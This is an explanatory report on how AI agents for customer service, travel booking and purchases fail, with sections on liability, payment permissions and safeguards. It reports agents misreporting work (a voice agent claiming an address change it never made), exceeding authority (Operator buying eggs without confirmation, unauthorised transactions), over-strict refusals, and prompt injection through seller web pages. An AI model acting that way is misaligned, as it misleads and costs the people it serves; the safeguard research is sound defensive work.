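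New York City's chatbot for business owners, launched in the autumn of 2023, gave wrong advice about the law. Reporters found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that a city commissioner, Kevin Kim, had referred to the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can’t happen to government".

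The city added warnings and improved some answers, but the problems continued. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the chatbot told auditors it had no information about business waste, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. In another test, the chatbot couldn't help with "kid 5 year old" but could with "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this might particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

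The audit also shows how silent users can make a service look good. People asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of those pressed thumbs-down. The city's technology office calculated negative feedback as about 2% of all answers, which treats everyone who stayed silent as satisfied. The auditors calculated it as 71% of ratings, which probably overstates the problem, since annoyed people may be more likely to press a button.

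A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had removed it by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city still uses AI for narrower jobs. For example, when residents send a photo of a problem to its 311 information service, AI matches it to the right kind of request, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

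### Who is liable when the agent is wrong?

The Air Canada ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. But Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes the same position. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

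The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law it explains is. Customers can also sue for breach of contract. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses* explains that they have to sue the business, because under UK law the AI agent isn't a party to the contract. Whether the business can then recover the money from the agent's supplier depends on the contract between them.

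These rules settle who should pay, but many customers will never claim what they are owed. Moffatt went to a tribunal over C$812, but few people would. Suppose an airline's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 passengers $400 each, and one passenger in 20 pursues the claim and wins. The airline pays $20,000 and keeps $380,000 that it owes. A regulator can change this by acting on all 1,000 cases at once. The CMA advises businesses to fix a faulty agent quickly, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

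The CMA also expects businesses to have an experienced person regularly review the agent's conversations. For refunds, the reviewer should check that the agent has understood each request and applied the right time limits and amounts. Businesses should also tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions.

### Pleasing the customer and following the policy

The chatbot gave Moffatt the answer he would have wanted. An agent that correctly told him to apply before travelling might have got a worse rating from him. Every customer service agent faces this conflict between pleasing the customer and following the policy.

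Some customers will try to trick an agent into giving them refunds they aren't owed. They may invent a death in the family, claim that a clerk has already promised the refund, or tell the agent to ignore its instructions. They can also keep trying, since an agent may grant a request in one chat after refusing it in another, as GPT-4o-mini did in testing. If an agent correctly refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who starts ten new chats has about a 40% chance of getting the money (1 − 0.95^10). This is harder to do with human clerks, because ten phone calls take much longer than ten chats and a clerk may notice the earlier calls in the customer's record.

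A successful trick can also spread. If a customer posts the wording online and 1,000 people use it to get $200 each, the airline loses $200,000 before it finds the problem. It can prevent much of this by having the payment software check the fare type and date, so that persuading the agent isn't enough to get the money. This check doesn't work for exceptions that depend on the customer's story, such as a bereavement. For those, the airline has to ask for proof, accept some fraud, or leave the decision to a clerk.

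An agent can also be too strict. Suppose a British shop accepts returns for 14 days and a customer's new kettle stops working on day 20. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, customers generally have 30 days to reject faulty goods and get their money back. An agent that follows the shop's policy and refuses would therefore break the law. The customer would give the agent a low rating, but so would a customer it had rightly refused. The shop can tell the two cases apart only by checking the agent's decisions against the law as well as its own policy.

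### Why phone calls are harder

Customers with urgent or complicated problems often prefer to phone, and agents do considerably worse on the phone than in writing. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) turned 278 of the simulated airline, shop and telecom tasks into spoken calls. A language model wrote the caller's words, and other software turned them into speech. Half of the test used clear American voices on a quiet line, while the other half added accents, background noise, interruptions and a poor connection.

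| Agent | Tasks completed on clear calls | Tasks completed on realistic calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's voice model | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI's voice model | 49% | 35% |
| xAI's voice model | 51% | 38% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks over text. A text agent can reason for as long as it needs before replying, while a phone agent has to keep the conversation going.

Accents affected the three models very differently. On the shop tasks, they cut the success rate of xAI's model from 48% to 30% but barely changed the rate for Google's model. An airline could therefore choose a model that serves most of its callers well but fails many of those with a particular accent. Ray and colleagues caution that the exact figures may not hold for real callers because the accents were computer-generated.

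Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and found that identifying the caller was the most common obstacle. The agents often got names and email addresses wrong, even when callers spelled them letter by letter. When that happened, the agents couldn't open the caller's account, so they couldn't do anything else the caller needed, however well they understood the rest of the conversation.

Suppose an airline identifies callers by a nine-letter surname and a six-character booking code, and the agent hears each character correctly 98% of the time. It will get all 15 right in only about 74% of calls (0.98^15). Asking the caller to repeat the name helps if noise from a passing car caused the mistake, but much less if the agent consistently hears the caller's "B" as "P".

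Besides mishearing callers, the agents broke rules, forgot the second half of a request, and reported work they hadn't done. One told a caller that it had updated her shipping address when it had made no tool call. On the phone, the caller has no written record to check, so she may not discover the mistake until the parcel goes to her old home.

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that in April 2026 a newer xAI model, which reasons before it speaks, completed 67% of the tasks, up from 38% for xAI's earlier model about two months before. That is still well below the best text agents, which complete about 85%. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a harder test published in August, placed voice agents in six simulated settings, and no agent succeeded more than 67.4% of the time in any of them. In the setting where events continued while the agent was talking, the best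 agent succeeded 53.3% of the time.

An airline could solve the problem of misheard names without better speech recognition, by recognising the caller's phone number or texting a link for confirming the booking. The agent would still handle the spoken request, and only callers without a mobile phone or an up-to-date number on file would have to spell their names.

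## What happens when agents book travel and make purchases?

An airline's own agent works inside the airline's systems, where a clerk can usually reverse its mistakes. A traveller's agent works outside those systems and doesn't know which exceptions the clerks would make. If it buys the wrong ticket, it depends on the airline to take the ticket back.

### Booking one flight

A traveller in New York tells her agent, "Get me to Lisbon for a wedding at 2 pm on Saturday 12 June, for under $700." Each step of the job has its own typical error:

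| Step | What the agent does | Typical error | When she is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences | Turns the request into dates, a budget and other conditions | Plans to leave on 12 June, though the overnight flight lands on the 13th | When she reads the itinerary |
| Search | Looks up flights | Enters 12/06 on an American site, which treats it as 6 December | When she reads the confirmation |
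| Comparison | Picks the best offer | Prefers a fare that is cheaper only because it excludes a bag | At the airport |
| Passenger details | Enters her name, birth date and passport number | Enters "Kate" when her passport has "Katherine" | At check-in |
| Payment | Chooses the fare type and pays | Buys a non-refundable fare | When her plans change |
| Later changes | Rebooks if something comes up | Buys a new outbound flight and ignores the old one | When she tries to fly home |

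Booking sites catch few of these errors. A site will reject a date in the past or a card number with a missing digit, but it will accept 6 December or the name Kate even if the agent entered the wrong date or name.

Some of the errors cost far more than others. Airlines often correct a small misspelling for free, but most don't let a passenger transfer a ticket to someone else. If the agent picks the wrong profile from a family account and books a ticket for the traveller's sister, the traveller may have to buy a second ticket. The error in the last row can be just as expensive. When a passenger misses her outbound flight, airlines commonly cancel the rest of the ticket, including the flight home. The agent entered everything correctly but didn't account for that rule.

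### When a booking meets every instruction and is still wrong

The agent finds a $640 flight that leaves on Friday evening, connects in Madrid and lands in Lisbon at 12:50 on Saturday. The booking meets every instruction, but it leaves the traveller 70 minutes to get through the airport, change and reach the wedding. For $690, still within her budget, she could have flown a day earlier. She didn't ask for a safety margin because a friend booking the trip would have allowed for one.

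PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The person has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. Booking a flight alone means choosing bags, seats, airports, connections and cancellation terms. If the traveller has eight unstated preferences and the agent guesses each one correctly 95% of the time, it gets all eight right in about 66% of bookings (0.95^8).

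The agent could ask about everything, but a traveller who has to answer twelve questions might as well book the flight herself. Let q be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and a the cost of the traveller's time and patience. If her answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

qL > a.

With invented figures, and $1 as the cost of a question:

| Choice | Chance that the guess is wrong | Cost if it is wrong | Average loss from guessing | Should the agent ask? |
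| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aisle or window seat | 40% | $2 | $0.80 | No |
| Checked bag | 30% | $40 | $12 | Yes |
| Refundable fare | 20% | $150 | $30 | Yes |
| Name as in her passport | 3% | $200 | $6 | Yes |

The agent should ask the traveler for her name even when it is nearly sure of it. Its guess about her seat is little better than chance, but a wrong guess there hardly matters.

Free cancellation lowers L. If the traveller has a day to cancel, the agent can book a good fare first and ask her afterwards, but this works only if she reads the message in time.

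The rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate q. In the Princeton tests, the most accurate agent's confidence barely separated its successes from its failures. An agent also can't ask about a preference it hasn't noticed. Her past bookings would help with seats and bags, but someone who always takes the cheapest flight for a weekend away may not want to do so for a wedding. Showing her a specific trade-off may be better than asking what she prefers in general. If the agent told her that the cheapest flight lands 70 minutes before the ceremony and that $50 more would get her there a day earlier, she could decide in seconds.

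### The $31 eggs

In early 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites through its own browser, to find "cheap eggs" for delivery. Operator bought some, spending $31.43 on the grocery service Instacart without getting the confirmation that OpenAI required before any purchase. Rabanser and colleagues cite this purchase as an example of unreliable behaviour.

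Fowler had asked the agent only to search for cheap eggs, but it bought them. It also overlooked that "cheap" obviously covers the delivery charges as well as the eggs. He lost little, but the same mistake with a flight could have cost hundreds of dollars.

The confirmation failed because it depended on the agent to stop and ask. On a shopping site with a saved card, a purchase may take only one more click, and the site has no way to check whether the agent asked anyone first. A payment system outside the agent can require the user's approval instead. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, the card network releases a means of payment only after the user has approved the purchase. An agent that doesn't ask therefore can't pay, unless it is logged in to a shop that already has the user's card.

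### What agents can buy in late 2026

ChatGPT Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at letting people buy things through ChatGPT. The first, Instant Checkout, began in autumn 2025 with Etsy sellers. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI quickly moved away from it and by March had introduced a new way to find and compare products.

ChatGPT Wallet works with OpenAI's "dots" agents and is open only to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the approval screen shows the proposed purchase, the price and the card, and the user confirms with a fingerprint scan or something similar. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits the users set on spending, categories or time.

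Google has gone further in some areas. On 17 November 2026 it made the task mode of its Gemini app free in six countries. The agent can sign in to websites with stored passwords, pay by card and, in most American states, phone businesses. Google acknowledges that the agent makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, can take payment for hotels with ten American partners, but people who find a flight there still have to buy it from the airline or a booking site (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*).

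Most travel companies that work with chatbots also keep the payment on their own pages. Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps inside ChatGPT in July 2026, and neither takes payment there. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) cites research by the consulting firm Accenture in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy for them. Southwest's ChatGPT plug-in looks up and compares flights (Vasile, 2026, *Southwest Adds ChatGPT Plug-In*). Delta's own assistant can book and change flights once the customer logs in, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026).

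These limits come less from the models' abilities than from the airlines' business. Rijo points to fraud controls, complicated fares and the economics of selling tickets through intermediaries. An agent has already bought a real ticket in a demonstration that Mastercard, the travel technology company Travelport and two partners announced on 12 November. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that the agent found the flight, paid and had the ticket issued, but the companies gave no date for a public service.

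A day earlier, United Airlines had banned customers from using AI agents to book flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that United said agents might make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend miles. The airline also objected to agents checking passengers in, because travellers must personally confirm that their luggage contains nothing forbidden.

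That last reason applies to check-in, so it doesn't explain a ban on booking. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, thinks United mainly wants to avoid another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers. The wording of the ban fits his view. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new contract clause, which covers agents that only search for flights and applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A traveller who checks every detail before her agent pays would still break the contract, and Cross reports that United can cancel such a booking.

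Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site. In 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser shopped there for users. At the time, Amazon was testing its own feature, Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other brands' websites. So whether an agent can complete a purchase often depends on which company runs it.

### How often they succeed

Language models once struggled even to plan a trip. In *TravelPlanner*, a 2024 test, models had to plan trips of several days within a budget, and GPT-4 met all the conditions in only 0.6% of its plans. Other researchers soon raised the success rate above 90% by having a model translate each request into formal conditions and using an ordinary program to find a plan that met them. Some of these were common-sense conditions that the traveller hadn't mentioned, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The program could meet them because the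 researchers had written them down, but nobody can write down every preference of a real traveller.

Real websites add further difficulties. On *Online-Mind2Web*, a 2025 test with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, Operator completed 61% of the tasks. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this figure is a poor guide to how well Gemini or dots would perform. Tests on live sites are also limited because researchers who want to measure completed purchases have to pay for them.

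Agents can also fail at a more basic step, which is using the apps connected to them. In a hands-on trial in July 2026, the travel news site Skift connected apps from Booking.com, Expedia and Viator to ChatGPT (*The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning*, 2026). Each time, ChatGPT first said that it couldn't use the app, and used it only after more prompting. Claude had little trouble with its travel apps. The trial was a small snapshot, and this kind of failure is mostly harmless because the traveller can see that nothing has happened.

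The simulated airline tasks are still some of the best evidence on how agents handle fares and refunds, although the agent in them works for the airline. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *New Paper* that wrong charges remain common in these tasks. This is a good reason to let an agent find the flight but have the traveller pay, even if the airline would accept the agent's payment.

### What a signed payment permission can prevent

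A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whether a person authorised it. Several payment schemes now use digital signatures to verify this. The user's device combines a record of the permission with a secret key to produce a code. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one digit of the price.

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a shopper who is present signs the exact basket and its price. A shopper who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a flight to Lisbon for under $700, and the agent may buy whatever meets them. VentureBeat describes the result as a trail connecting the user's request to the final transaction. Purchases in Google's own task mode also have spending caps, according to Newsroom America.

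The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, replaces the card number with a payment token, a code valid for one purchase at one merchant, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its payment company then process the order like any other.

The card networks have similar schemes. In the November flight demonstration, the traveller approved a specific booking and amount, and Mastercard's system would have stopped the payment if the transaction hadn't matched. Visa ties a token to one agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Users can set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and require approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

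All of these schemes protect the card number, which the agent never sees. They are much less use against the errors in the Lisbon booking:

| Error | If she approves the exact purchase | If she only sets limits in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller charges $900 for a $640 ticket | The scheme blocks it | A $700 cap blocks it |
| The agent buys the same ticket twice | A single-use token blocks the second payment | Only a cap on total spending blocks it |
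| The agent picks the wrong date | She has to notice | The limits must include the date |
| The agent misspells her name | She has to notice | Nothing blocks it |
| The agent buys a non-refundable fare | The screen must show the fare terms, and she has to notice | The limits must require a refundable fare |
| The flight lands 70 minutes before the wedding | She has to notice | The limits must include an arrival time |

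A signature proves only that the traveller approved a record. If the agent misunderstood her and she signed without looking closely, she may have approved a purchase she didn't want.

Users also need to set spending caps carefully. Fortune (2026) describes PayBox, a wallet that users fund for a Claude or ChatGPT agent and can restrict to purchases under $100. With only that restriction, 20 mistaken purchases could cost almost $2,000. Putting just $300 in the wallet limits the total loss to $300, but it also prevents the agent from buying the Lisbon ticket.

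The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard, logs the terms an agent accepts before it pays and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS. It could stop an agent from buying a non-refundable fare without approval, if someone has classed such fares as risky.

### Instructions planted in web pages

So far, the errors have been accidental, but some sellers will try to cause them. A shopping agent has to read pages written by strangers, and its language model receives them as text, just as it receives the user's request. A dishonest seller's page can therefore include instructions that a human visitor would ignore or never see. If the agent follows them, it may favour that seller's product, pay too much or reveal personal details.

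Developers train models to treat such text as information, not orders, but no training has made this completely reliable. Princeton's reliability scores don't measure this problem because Rabanser and colleagues tested accidental faults and ordinary rewording, not deliberate attacks.

Payment permissions limit the damage but don't eliminate it. A token for one merchant can't be used at another, and a thief can't steal a card number from an agent that doesn't have it. But a seller can still trick the agent into buying an overpriced suitcase for $95 under a $100 cap, and the signed record will look normal. Restricting the agent to known shops helps more, though it also rules out bargains elsewhere.

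### Who pays for a mistaken booking?

Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt because its own chatbot misled him. But if a traveller's own agent books the wrong date, the airline is not at fault. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract that no person has reviewed.

Her best remedy is to cancel quickly. For bookings made at least a week before departure, US rules require airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted price for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The rules don't cover hotels or independent booking sites, though many of those sites offer something similar. An agent that uses an unfamiliar site to save $10 may therefore give up her right to cancel, possibly without her knowledge.

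How much the rule helps depends on how soon she notices the mistake. Say the agent buys a non-refundable $640 ticket for the wrong date. If 70% of travellers in her position notice within a day, the average loss is $192. If the flight leaves in five days, the rule doesn't apply and the loss may be the full $640.

Mistakes in ordinary shopping are usually easier to reverse than mistakes in booking travel. Many shops accept returns, and in the European Union people can send back most goods they buy online within 14 days. That right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for particular dates, because an airline can't resell an empty seat after take-off. An agent that books a flight for the wrong day may therefore waste the whole fare, whereas ordering the wrong kettle usually causes only some inconvenience.

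A card dispute would probably not help her either. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge isn't unauthorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. She gave the agent some authority when she gave it access to her card. It is less clear what happens when the agent exceeds her instructions, as Operator did with the eggs. She can also dispute a charge for something that never arrived or wasn't as described, and ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's protection in such cases. But that protection wouldn't apply here, because the airline is ready to provide the flight the agent ordered.

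Banks often lack the evidence to decide these cases. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed permission could fill that gap if it records enough detail, such as whether the traveller approved 12 June or 6 December. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that Google's protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. According to Fortune (2026), Visa executive Jack Forestell has suggested that disputes might be handled differently when both the shopper and the merchant acted properly but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases.

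The company that made the agent is often in the best position to prevent the error, but its terms may limit how much the user can recover. For example, OpenAI's terms for American consumers in December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the past year. If banks instead take the money back from the seller, the seller will pay for misunderstandings between customers and their agents that it had no way of detecting, and will have another reason to block agents.

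## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Most companies that run agents limit how much an agent can do before a person looks at its work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in regular use or on trial. Of those systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, 47% took fewer than five, and people judged the outputs of 74%. Fourteen of the 20 teams interviewed used a model without training it further. Teams said that training takes a lot of work and that they may have to start again when a new version of the model comes out.

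Many of the teams also restricted their agents' access to systems the agents could damage. One agent investigates faults in a company's software and writes a report for engineers, but can't change the software. Another has only the access rights of the employee who uses it. Just over half of the surveyed agents served the company's own staff, who can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

These percentages are rough, because only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own contacts and recruited many of the survey respondents at events for people who build agents. They also studied only projects that had reached at least a trial. The results therefore can't show that short runs and human checks made those projects succeed, since failed projects may have had them too.

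The data come from April to November 2025, and the other broad study of practice is no newer. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract themes from 138 conference talks given up to September 2025. It found that teams increasingly start with simple tasks and widen an agent's autonomy in stages. Practice has since changed, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that an automatic check, instead of the user, would approve most of its coding agent's actions.

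### Narrow permissions and spending limits

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. To move the Lisbon passenger to Thursday, the airline's agent needs to read her bookings, search for flights, change a booking and refund a fare difference. For the refund, a tool that takes only a booking number would be safer than a general payment tool that takes a card number and an amount. Ordinary software would work out the difference and send it to the original card, so the agent couldn't refund the wrong amount or pay the wrong person's card, though it could still pick the wrong one of her two bookings.

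*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested very narrow permissions on five small and medium-sized models, using tasks in which attackers try to redirect an agent. When the agents could read the customer's records but couldn't change anything, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks needed no changes, they did as well as before. Read-only access is therefore an excellent safeguard for an agent that answers questions, but it would stop the airline's agent from doing most of its job.

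Spending limits are less drastic, but a limit on each payment isn't enough. If the agent misreads a rule and wrongly pays 1,000 passengers $40 each, a limit of $50 per refund stops none of the payments, while a limit of $2,000 a day stops the agent after 50. The drawback is that correct refunds above either limit have to wait for a clerk.

### Rules enforced in ordinary code

An agent can break a rule it has been told to follow unless the software enforces that rule. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the policy document for the simulated airline in the earlier tests states twice that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules. An agent that forgets one of these rules can therefore cancel a ticket it shouldn't.

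Sankar and colleagues closed this gap with a program that stands between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the program looks up the actual booking, checks the call against the written rules, and runs it or refuses. It also refuses if it can't find the information a rule needs. The agent can't get past it by claiming the customer has agreed, because the program accepts only a confirmation the customer gave on a separate screen. The researchers also proved mathematically that the program applies the rules exactly as written.

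On the simulated airline, shop and telecom tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, while agents with the program in place made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the program blocked calls without explanation. When it also identified the broken rule, success fell only to 70.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Those results cover only the rules that the researchers could write as code. A language model also checked the conversations for any breach of policy, and found breaches in 9.7% of them without the program and 6.5% with it. Its judgements are approximate, but they suggest that about two-thirds of the breaches remained.

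Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, offer an explanation. They estimate that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance or got a clear yes before booking. Code that looks only at the tool call can't tell. They compared such code with a second language model that reads the whole conversation before each change, and either lets the change through or tells the agent what is missing. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts (pass^4):

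| Agent | No guard | Rules in code | Checker that reads the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The coded rules made Claude worse because they blocked too much. With the rules, it reliably handled all 24 tasks that called for a refusal, up from 23 without a guard, but it reliably completed only 5 of the 26 tasks that called for a change, down from 13. The checker avoided this problem because it had access to the conversation, which showed what the customer had agreed to. When Kang and colleagues removed that access from one version of the checker, the agent failed all 104 of its attempts at tasks that required a change.

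With only 50 tasks, some of the differences for individual models could be due to chance, although the pooled results support an overall benefit. The checker also requires an extra model call before every change, and it can still miss errors. An airline would do best to use code to check amounts, dates and who owns a booking, and a model for checks that depend on what the passenger said.

A company can find overly strict rules with little effort by running them on old conversations that went well. *NOMOS* (2026) describes such a test, in which a rule requiring confirmation would have blocked five of the six bookings that agents made in successful runs. The software didn't flag the rule because it flags only those that block at least 90% of such actions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a stricter approach. Its software drops any check that reports violations too often, since real violations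 are rare. This removed 17 of 86 airline checks.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a check can also go out of date unless the software ties it to the version of the record it examined. If the agent checks at 10:00 that a ticket is refundable and the passenger uses it to board at 10:05, the software should reject a refund at 10:10.

Rules can also depend on what the agent has read. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) track which messages and documents could have influenced each action. Their software can block an email to an outsider if the agent has read both a confidential file and a document from a stranger, since the stranger may have planted instructions to leak the file. It would allow the same email if the agent had read only public documents.

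### Confirmation steps

A confirmation step lets a person stop an action that no rule forbids, such as buying a flight that lands 70 minutes before a wedding. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on the agent that later bought the $31 eggs, contains some of the earliest figures on this safeguard. Without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors on 100 everyday tasks. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from these errors by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

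Newer models need the reminder less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results with and without a written policy that tells the model when to ask for approval:

| Share of test runs with… | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| an unauthorised transaction, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| an unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| any harmful unintended outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
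| any harmful unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra. Even after reading instructions about when to ask, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of these runs. High scores on other tests don't rule out unauthorised transactions. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* gives Sol 0.98 for confirming financial actions, yet Sol made them without authorisation in 7.4% of the runs above. An airline that needs a confirmation every time should set its payment software to require one.

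Even when the agent asks for permission, the user may not read the request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic tested how carefully people read them. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

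If an agent asks for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should, and people catch 13.6% of the errors they see, confirmation stops only about 12.5% of errors. In the earlier example, each error cost $200 and a $1 human check caught 90% of errors, so an airline with a 95% success rate gained $2.75 per request. If the check catches only 13.6% of errors, the airline loses $4.89 per request.

A traveller buying her own ticket would probably do better than those testers, who were working on someone else's code, and a date and a price are easier to understand than a computer command. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Still, the decline during long sessions is a good reason to ask rarely. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Plans may need more correction, but people may also think harder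 about a question that comes up once.

An agent that seldom asks for approval may take harmful actions without review. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) used 2,158 recorded runs of an older agent to calculate when different approval rules would have interrupted it. Requiring approval only for severe actions would have produced 1,087 requests across 1,209 harmless runs, but would have covered only 9 of the 29 actions that attackers had caused. A rule based also on what the agent had read would have covered all 29, but would have produced 1,904 requests.

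For the Lisbon change, one request could cover everything: "Cancel your seat on Friday 11 June, fly on Thursday 10 June at 9:40, and get €40 back." Sankar and colleagues make each approval valid only once and only for one exact action. So if the Thursday flight sells out while the passenger is reading the request, the agent has to ask again before it books another flight.

### Delayed execution and undo

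The airline can also give people more time to notice a mistake. It could wait two hours before sending a refund to the bank, so that a passenger who reads her confirmation and sees the wrong booking can stop the payment. Waiting works less well for a flight change because the Thursday seat may sell out. The airline could instead move her immediately and hold her Friday seat for two hours.

Suppose, as before, that a wrong change costs $20 to reverse while the old seat is still available and $400 once someone has bought it. Suppose also that the agent gets 2% of changes wrong, that passengers notice half of those errors within two hours, and that the old seat would otherwise sell in that time. Holding the seat for two hours then saves an average of $3.80 per change (0.02 × 0.5 × $380), which is worthwhile if the hold costs the airline less than that in lost sales. On a half-empty flight, the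 hold costs almost nothing but also saves little, because the seat probably wouldn't have sold.

Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for undoing an action completely. Someone must have recorded how things were before, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore them without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A sold Friday seat doesn't meet the last two, however good the airline's records are.

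Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, from file editors to payment services. Of the 203 that can change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class. Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but that figure depends on how often agents use each tool, whereas Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once. Their classification is a draft. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from AI, he agreed with 75 and considered 67 others too optimistic.

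Restoring a saved copy can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an earlier version of a file erased work that someone else had added since. Similarly, if an agent moved a passenger to the wrong flight and she then added a suitcase to her booking, restoring the old record would delete the entry for the suitcase.

The alternative is to reverse each action separately. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs every tool call and, when something goes wrong, works backwards through the log, running a matching action to undo each call. For the Lisbon request, it might reclaim the €40 and then move the booking back to Friday. But if the software can't find a matching action, it treats the call as having no effects to reverse. That would be a mistake for the message telling the passenger that she now flies on Thursday, because she would turn up on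 the wrong day even though the airline's record was correct.

A reversal can also fail halfway, so it needs the same protection against repeated calls that Nubank builds into its tools. Few developers have tested how well any of this works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that store information over long periods, found that these agents increasingly detect problems but much less often undo the consequences.

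### When should an agent hand a case to a person?

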